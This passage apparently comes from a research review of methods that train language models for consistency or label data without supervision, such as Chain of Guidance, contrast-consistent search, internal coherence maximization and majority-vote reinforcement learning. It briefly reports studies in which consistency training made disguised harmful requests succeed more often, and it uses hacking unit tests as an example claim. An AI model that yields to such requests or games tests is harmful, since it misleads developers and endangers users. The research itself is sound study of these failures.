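The gains did not carry over to reading comprehension. When Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the more consistent model on SQuAD, it did about as well as ordinary BERT on both the original questions and paraphrases of them. This may be because finding an answer in a passage depends little on recalling facts, or because the extra fine-tuning undid the earlier change.

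### Chain of Guidance

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, tested transfer to new datasets with larger models. Chain of Guidance uses a strong model, GPT-4, to write consistent training data for a weaker one:

1. GPT-4 writes four paraphrases of a question whose correct answer is known, using techniques such as replacing words with synonyms or rearranging the sentence.
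2. It answers each paraphrase.
3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. For each paraphrase, it chooses the best answer from a list containing the short answers, the known correct answer and "Don't know the correct answer".
5. The weaker model trains on the original question and its paraphrases, each paired with its chosen answer.

The method uses labels, since the correct answer is always on the list. Like the method of Zhao and colleagues, it applies a pointwise objective to paraphrased data.

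Raj and colleagues measured consistency with a classifier that scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly one answer implies another. On a sample of answers, its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.73. The table compares models trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, or on a mix of four datasets. Each model then answered held-out questions from the same source. Training updated all the models' weights.

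| Model and training data | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chain of Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.218 | 0.388 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.216 | 0.501 | 0.531 |
| Llama 2 7B, four datasets | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.374 |
| Llama 3 8B, four datasets | 0.195 | 0.333 | 0.365 |

Raj and colleagues report that their models became more than twice as consistent. On this measure, only Llama 3 on TruthfulQA did, though the other three came close. But ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 81% to 90% of the gain in all four cases. Chain of Guidance also turns each question into five training examples. If the ordinary fine-tuning used only the original questions, it had a fifth as much data, and the remaining gain could come from that difference.

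To test transfer, the researchers measured the consistency of models trained on TruthfulQA on CommonsenseQA, AmbigQA and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The models with fully updated weights were markedly more consistent on all three. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, consistency on the new datasets fell slightly for Llama 2 and rose slightly for Llama 3.

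Full fine-tuning also harmed other skills more than LoRA did, and accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell significantly. Raj and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA in practice, even though it transferred poorly.

The LoRA version of Llama 3 was also tested on less familiar kinds of question. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, consistency was 0.084 before training, 0.102 after ordinary fine-tuning on TruthfulQA and 0.134 with Chain of Guidance. Most of the gain here came from Chain of Guidance, but the answers still rarely agreed. On adversarial rewrites of TruthfulQA questions, consistency barely changed, from 0.375 before training to 0.371 after.

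Transfer results are mixed across methods. Group-similarity rewards carried over from one set of long-answer questions to another, while consistency fine-tuning worked on new writing styles but hardly at all when the validator's question changed format. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* reports accuracy gains of 0.6 to 4.3 points on three benchmarks outside its training domain.

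### What ordinary fine-tuning does by itself

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good replies, can make a model more consistent even though its objective never compares the model's answers with each other. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. The last two rows show results on BECEL, a benchmark that measures whether a model's classifications stay the same under paraphrase and change correctly under negation.

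| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 31.1% | 33.6% to 45.3% |
| Accuracy gap between the best and worst of three MMLU instructions | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 1.1 points |
| Consistency on ParaRel | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% |
| Consistency under paraphrase (BECEL) | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% |
| Consistency under negation (BECEL) | 42.3% | 42.8% to 51.9% |

All ten versions improved on every measure except ParaRel, where six gained more than 1.4 points, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference. The researchers gave the base model and the tuned models different prompts, to suit how each had been trained, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

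This may be partly because instruction datasets phrase similar requests in many ways. Fierro and colleagues also found that the tuned models recalled more facts related to the subject of a question. Higher accuracy alone would increase agreement. If a model answers two versions of a yes/no question independently and is right 60% of the time, its answers agree 52% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they agree 82% of the time.

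Ordinary maths training can have the same side effect. *Beyond Compression* (2026) measured how often a model could solve all three paraphrases of a problem, with 16 attempts at each. For Qwen3-4B, this share rose from 26% before post-training to 58% after supervised fine-tuning and 84% in the final version. For DSMath-7B, it rose from 5% to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and was 20% after reinforcement learning.

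Comparing a consistency-trained model only with the untrained one attributes every effect of fine-tuning to the consistency objective. A study of consistency training therefore needs a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary data in the same answer style. ParaRel's version without the consistency loss comes close to such a control, and comparing against it reduced the apparent effect by almost half.

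### From one kind of consistency to another

Pres and colleagues conjecture that consistency training could generalise to new relations, as instruction tuning did to new instructions, but they do not test this experimentally.

Pres and colleagues argue that consistency training constrains abilities a model already has and doesn't have to teach new ones, which is one reason to take the possibility of transfer seriously. If paraphrase training made a model draw its factual answers from a single picture of the world, its answers to negated questions should improve too.

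Instruction-tuning tasks share a skill, doing what the text asks, that new tasks also need. Paraphrase training is only partly analogous, because it can reward a model for giving similarly worded prompts the same answer. This works for paraphrases but fails for negations, because "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" and "Is it false that Lima is the capital of Peru?" share most of their words but have opposite answers. Training on paraphrases and negations together would penalise this habit, so transfer to unseen relations is more plausible after training on a broad mixture of relations than on any single one.

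Training on one relation has not transferred well to others. Calanzone and colleagues trained only on implication, which nearly destroyed consistency under negation, and BCT did not improve consistency across paraphrases.

Gautam and colleagues came closest to a direct test in 2026, by training Gemma 3 27B against one kind of failure and testing it on others. BCT on disguised harmful requests reduced the effect of users' suggested answers to 42% of its original size, although the training data contained no such suggestions. But disguised harmful requests, the failure the training targeted, succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after. The improvement on suggestions might therefore have come from something other than consistency, and the comparison has no ordinary fine-tuning control.

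Transfer was also sometimes harmful. Training the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse. They conclude that training transfers when two problems need the same correction and can backfire when they need opposite ones. If that holds for logical relations, transfer between paraphrase and negation would be difficult, since a paraphrase requires the same answer and a negation requires the opposite. Their tests all involve ignoring added or surrounding text, so they don't settle whether it does.

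Other evidence also suggests that negation is a separate difficulty. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers solved 94% of unseen logic problems but struggled with problems that negated an operator never negated in training. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 was consistent across 86.6% of families of reformulated questions, far more than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but managed only 50% on nested negations. More capable models may become more consistent without special training, but not equally in every respect. The second paper leaves the question of whether consistency training would help to future work.

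A search for research up to October 2026 found no experiment that trains a model on paraphrases and tests it on negation. A direct test of the conjecture would train a model on several kinds of relation, excluding negation, and compare its consistency under negation with that of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. This control is needed because instruction tuning alone raised consistency under negation by 0.5 to 9.6 points in the comparison by Fierro and colleagues, so a gain of a few points over the untrained model would not show that consistency training had transferred.

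## Coherence as a substitute for labels

Most of the methods so far use agreement to correct a model's existing answers. A more ambitious idea is to use agreement to label a whole dataset. Telling true statements from false ones helps a model predict text, so pretraining should already have given it some internal representation of truth. True answers are also consistent with each other, which false ones mostly aren't. The labelling that is most consistent according to the model should therefore be the true one.

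If the argument holds, developers could train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably. The argument's weak point is the claim that false answers don't fit together, since a conspiracy theory can be coherent too.

### Training a probe on consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and returns the probability that a statement is true:

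1. Answer each yes/no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train the probe p to minimise a loss that uses no labels.

With x⁺ for the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ for the text ending in "No", the loss is

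$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\right)$$

The first term of the loss enforces negation consistency by penalizing the probe when its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't sum to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

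The loss can sort statements into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true. Wei and colleagues proved the same limit for classifiers trained without labels. Burns and colleagues report whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy, so their evaluation uses a little information from the labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the prompt began with a list of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt, rather than the false answers in it, may have caused the drop. This weakens the result as evidence of hidden knowledge.

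Much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the consistency loss. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, to the differences between paired activations, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. They took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning that a model represents it so prominently that a method can find it without labels.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

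Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize the loss without predicting truth. For any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, let h(q) = 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has zero loss. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. In this example, the probe predicts only whether the question has an even number of words. A second theorem shows that if the loss treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss.

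These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to compute the number of words in a question. The feature that the probe finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features of their own.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, to test unsupervised methods of judging whether film reviews were positive. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of every method fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and a clustering method separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many but not all of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes did the same, some of them perfectly, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

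A more realistic version of the experiment added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only be detecting whether the same word appears twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer.

Another experiment avoids that problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. In the prompt, she sorts texts by topic and mislabels only those about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. They were accurate on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed.

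Adding more logical constraints, such as implication, might rule out features that track irrelevant words such as "banana" and "shed". But Farquhar and colleagues expect such constraints to be less useful for distinguishing a model's beliefs from other people's. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent what different groups and individuals believe, and those beliefs can satisfy the same constraints as the model's own.

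### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add the requirement that the model be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that meet this requirement and then trains the language model on them, whereas CCS trains only a probe.

For a dataset D of examples x_i with labels y_i, mutual predictability is

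$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr)$$

The notation D \ (x_i, y_i) means every labelled example except the i-th. To compute the i-th term, ICM puts these examples in the prompt and measures the model's probability for y_i. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can recognise.

"Label everything true" is also a rule that a model can recognise, so ICM subtracts a count of logical contradictions, I(D):

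$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constraints are that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and that if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
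2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing what it is meant to do. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each labelling gives all four labels the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so two contradictions subtract 4 points.

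| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | U, with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 70% | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 30% | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 | −14.3 |

The correct labelling, in the top row, does better than its opposite because the claims contain the word "harmless", and the model has learned what that means. CCS doesn't use the word's meaning, so it can't tell which group of claims is true. The mixed labelling does badly because no single idea of harmlessness fits all of its labels.

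The all-true labelling still scores highest because, with α at 50, a contradiction lowers U so little that a small gain in predictability outweighs it. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so they repair them directly during the search.

### The search

Trying every possible labelling is impossible for a dataset of any size, since a thousand true/false examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. ICM builds up its labels one at a time:

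1. Pick a few examples (eight, for instance), label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones get a much higher chance, for example 100 times higher.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples involved and choose the one with the highest U.
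5. Keep the new set of labels if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep the new set with probability exp(−d/T).
6. Repeat from step 2.

T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on, an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method. Accepting some worse labellings early on helps the search escape a bad start. With the published settings, T is 10 at the first step and about 1.3 by the thousandth, so the chance of accepting a 5-point drop falls from 61% to 2%.

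The order of steps 4 and 5 matters when an early label is wrong. Suppose ICM has wrongly labelled claim 1 true and correctly labelled claim 4 true. It then labels claim 2 true, which contradicts claim 1. If ICM scored the labels now, it might reject the correct new label because of the contradiction. Instead, it first compares "claim 1 true, claim 2 false" with "claim 1 false, claim 2 true". The second option fits with claim 4, so ICM chooses it and corrects the earlier mistake.

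The search took 2 to 4 steps per example on average. Starting from labels that were all wrong lowered accuracy only moderately. Without the logical term, results on TruthfulQA changed little, but on Alpaca, a set of user requests with two replies each, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

### What the labels were worth

Wen and colleagues turned each dataset into true/false judgements. The models judged whether TruthfulQA answers and GSM8K maths solutions were correct, which of two Alpaca replies was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths and the 70B version for the rest. The table gives accuracy with labels from different sources. "Reference labels" are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they come from a single crowd worker per example.

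| Task | Untrained model | CCS probe | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM scored within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks and beat the crowd workers' labels on Alpaca. On the gender task, five annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right, compared with 80% for ICM, so the method can bring out an ability that human labels would have hidden.

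Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on labels with the same accuracy but random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes also fit that understanding, and a developer would have trouble finding them by looking for labels to which the model assigns low probability.

The researchers also built a task they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and making its answers coherent could not reveal a preference it did not share.

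### A reward model without human labels

The 2025 version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Haiku in its assistant-training experiment. The January 2026 revision uses the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the assistant results below are for that model.

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant of ICM that splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and has it relabel the part left out. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

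The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant meets Anthropic's usual standard and don't directly measure how useful people find it.

Training on 5,000 human labels still produced a more accurate reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet. The labels helped most on two hard test sets, where the model trained on them reached 66% and most of the others were close to guessing. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. Wen and colleagues describe the unsupervised approach as limited by what the model can already do, which would explain why human labels helped most on the hardest examples.

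### How much of the gain needs the search

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether simpler methods work as well. The simplest puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and filling the prompt with correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take.

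A better method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the examples in the next. With a step that removes contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. Since this method never calculates mutual predictability, ICM's search may add little on these datasets. Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, because the model chooses each new label to fit the earlier ones.

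The results depended on the size of the dataset. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. One explanation is that a small training run brings out what a model can already do, while a larger one teaches it something new, which the model's own labels can't do. They didn't test ICM at this size because the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. With the 70B model, labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end chips.

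They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The contradiction test for that dataset groups answers by their correct labels, and requires two answers to a question to get the same label if both are right or both are wrong. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so they are in the same group. A model that correctly labels London as wrong therefore gets the other three labels right without any information about those cities. Wen and colleagues had repeated their experiments with the labels deleted to rule out leaks, but deleting the labels wouldn't remove this leak if the groups stayed in the data.

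Reproducing ICM also proved difficult. In one attempt on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. A developer without labels couldn't have known when to stop. One of the original researchers had reproduced the results on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code, so the method can work, but it seems fragile.

### Coherence as a penalty on complicated answers

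Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the joint probability the model assigns to them. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A highly coherent set has a short description under the model, because the later answers follow from the earlier ones.

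In their setting, a developer has N labelled examples and unlimited unlabelled ones. The aim is to find the set of answers π that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the labels} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 \mathcal{P}(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here P(π) is the probability of the answers under a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the labels, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The square root is a penalty on complicated answers. With N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, a set of answers with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a penalty of 0.32, and one with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ has a penalty of 0.63. The second, less coherent set would need to be 31 percentage points more accurate on the labelled examples to offset its larger penalty. With 100,000 labels, it would need to be only 3 points more accurate.

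Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the distribution that produces the correct answers. They argue that the closest prior available in practice is a pretrained language model. If they are right, the supervision in training without labels comes from the text the model was pretrained on.

The theory has several conditions:

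- The prior has to be a good approximation of the source of the correct answers. Pretraining fits a model to the text people write, so on questions where most of that text is wrong, the model may be a poor guide to the truth.
- The proof covers a developer who has some labels. For training with no labels at all, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when it reaches the same answers.
- The order in which the model sees the examples shouldn't matter. For examples in a prompt, that is only roughly true.
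- The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, so another method could still do better on a particular task.

ICM's objective, mutual predictability, also differs slightly from coherence because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. This can give false labels too high a score. Suppose a model gives a 9% probability that "Cusco is the capital of Peru" and "Peru's government sits in Cusco" are both true, 89% that both are false, and 1% to each of the two mixed cases. Coherence compares 9% with 89%. Under mutual predictability, each claim has a 90% probability (0.09/0.10) of being true if the other is true, and a 99% probability (0.89/0.90) of being false if the other is false. Multiplying the two predictions gives 81% for labelling both claims true and 98% for labelling both false. The correct labels still score higher, but by much less,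 because each false claim is likely to be true if the other is.

### When something else is more salient

The benchmarks in these studies are easier than the tasks the methods are meant for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three complications that real tasks are likely to have. They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it takes less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy.

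The first complication is that another feature can be more salient to the model than the truth. The researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a line saying that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and less than 2 when one was in the past or future tense. The size of the loss probably reflects how salient each feature is.

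The same thing happened with features that were already in the data. The researchers asked the model whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct, and nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception, a method that combines many PCA directions, didn't do as well on a similar test with offensive comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distracting features from the activations before looking for truth, but Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference when they tried it on the professor's opinion.

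The second complication is an unbalanced dataset. For example, someone looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of safe code. This should be a serious problem for CCS because if every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions to GSM8K problems were correct but, surprisingly, did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong.

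Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. The unsupervised methods did poorly on the command sequences even with balanced data, which the researchers attribute partly to irrelevant features such as sequence length.

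The third complication is questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that gun ownership is a basic freedom. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. The researchers measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from the maths, which is 50% if the method is equally confident about both and close to 100% if it is unsure about every opinion. No unsupervised method reached 60%, although some were good at the maths. Bootstrapping ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct. A model can easily predict those labels from one another, so they are coherent, but they aren't facts.

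### Moral judgements

Some researchers use ICM to extract opinions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to moral questions with four open models. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than labels from the chat versions of the same models. On ETHICS, which covers several moral theories, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, which involve comparing how pleasant two outcomes are.

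The answers counted as correct in these tests are the opinions of the people who labelled them. Norm Bank is meant to record what participants think, not to set a standard to follow. The ETHICS labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which the annotators disagreed. The study therefore shows that a model's most coherent moral labels resemble the majority view on questions where the majority is clear. Popular but mistaken moral beliefs could be just as coherent.

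ICM also appeared to reduce social bias. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the models statements that a group has a particular human right, for example that women have the right to equal pay, and measured how often the models rejected them. The average rejection rate was 12.0% for the original models, 9.9% for the chat versions and 4.1% for ICM's labels. But the expected answer to every statement is "true", so a method that gave them all the same label could score perfectly. Mutual predictability favours uniform labellings, which may account for part of the improvement.

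## When agreement leads to truth and when it fixes errors

Internal coherence maximization and most of the other label-free methods depend on the same argument, which papers rarely spell out:

1. True answers agree with each other.
2. Errors scatter, so a model's wrong answers to a question tend to differ.
3. Training for agreement moves a model towards the answer it already gives most often.
4. So training for agreement raises accuracy.

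Premise 1 is the safest, because two true statements can't contradict each other, and if a question has only one right answer, all correct answers must match. The premise is weaker when a question has many good answers, because two correct explanations may have a low similarity score and look like disagreement. It also doesn't rule out false answers agreeing just as well, so the argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3.

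### What a vote can correct

Suppose a developer asks a model the same yes/no question five times, and each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three answers are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

At p = 0.7 this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84%. At p = 0.4 it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or 32%. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong, and more votes amplify it further, so with 25 answers the two figures become 98% and 15%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, provided that p is above one half.

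Some questions are harder for a model than others, so p varies by question. Suppose the model answers half of the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%. A vote of five is right 99.9% of the time on the easy half and 41% on the hard half, which averages to about 70%, so voting gains almost nothing. With unlimited votes, the model would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

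Voting works better on open questions, because there are many possible wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common. In the table, the most common answer wins, with ties broken at random.

| How often the model is right | One answer | Vote of five | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every yes/no question | 70% | 84% | 100% |
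| 40% on every yes/no question | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 95% on half of the yes/no questions, 45% on the rest | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 40% on every open question, with six equally common wrong answers | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% on every open question, with one wrong answer given 45% of the time | 40% | about 40% | 0% |

The last column also shows the accuracy of a model trained until it always gives the answer that was most common before training. This training helps only if the share of questions whose most common answer is right exceeds the model's average accuracy before training.

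*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two ways a majority vote can fail. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or it may be right but a small sample happens to favour another. Sampling more answers fixes only the second failure. If the first is systematic, the resulting error may not shrink no matter how much data the developer adds.

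### How well agreement predicts correctness

Whether errors scatter is a question for experiments. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested how well stable answers predict correct ones. They put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitor numbers, and checked whether the answers changed. Their score is

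$$C3(x) = 1 - \tilde{D}\bigl(P(Y \mid x),\; P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

P(Y | x) is the model's distribution of answers to question x, and P^ℰ(Y | x) is the average of its answer distributions when different irrelevant sentences are placed before the question. D̃ is a distance between P and P^ℰ, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Both distributions were estimated from 30 answers each.

The table shows how well three kinds of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. The measure is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

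| Test | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Irrelevant sentences (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, school maths | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore, long factual answers | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval, programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

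Agreement predicts correctness fairly well on four of the six tests and only slightly better than chance on statistics. Measuring agreement across paraphrases of a question worked less well than repeating the same question on all six, perhaps because automatic paraphrasing sometimes changes the meaning. Agreement is also better for ranking answers than for estimating how likely they are to be correct. On SimpleQA, where most of the models did badly, agreement among repeated samples differed from accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points.

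Wu, Jiang and Aragam averaged each question's results over the 16 models and called a question "biased" if its accuracy was below the median and its consistency was above the median. The high-school statistics test had a large cluster of these questions, on which the models gave consistent but wrong answers. The researchers suspect the cause is common misconceptions that arise in training. If so, asking a second model would often produce the same mistake.

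These results support using agreement as a filter more than as a reward. An agreement score that separates questions a model probably gets right from those it probably gets wrong can select pseudo-labels, as FixMatch's threshold does, but it can't supply the right answer where the model is wrong. The models in the study also weren't trained to raise the score, and a model rewarded for agreement can increase it without becoming more accurate.

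### Reinforcement learning on the majority vote

The most direct way to reward agreement is to let the vote replace the label. For each question the model samples n answers, and each answer earns

$$r(y) = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}\right]$$

Suppose 20 of 32 answers are "Lima" and 12 are "Cusco". The "Lima" answers get a reward of 1 and the "Cusco" answers get 0, so an update moves the model towards "Lima". *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves premise 3 for this kind of reward. The probability of the most common answer converges to 1 during training, whether or not that answer is right.

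*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this reward to the test questions themselves, without their answers. The conference slides show single-answer accuracy rising from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 50.6% to 84.2% on MATH-500. The abstract gives a larger relative gain on AIME for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 211% compared with 159% in the slides. The trained models also beat a majority vote by the original model. Since the vote was their only supervision, training on some questions probably helped with others, an effect the table of votes above leaves out.

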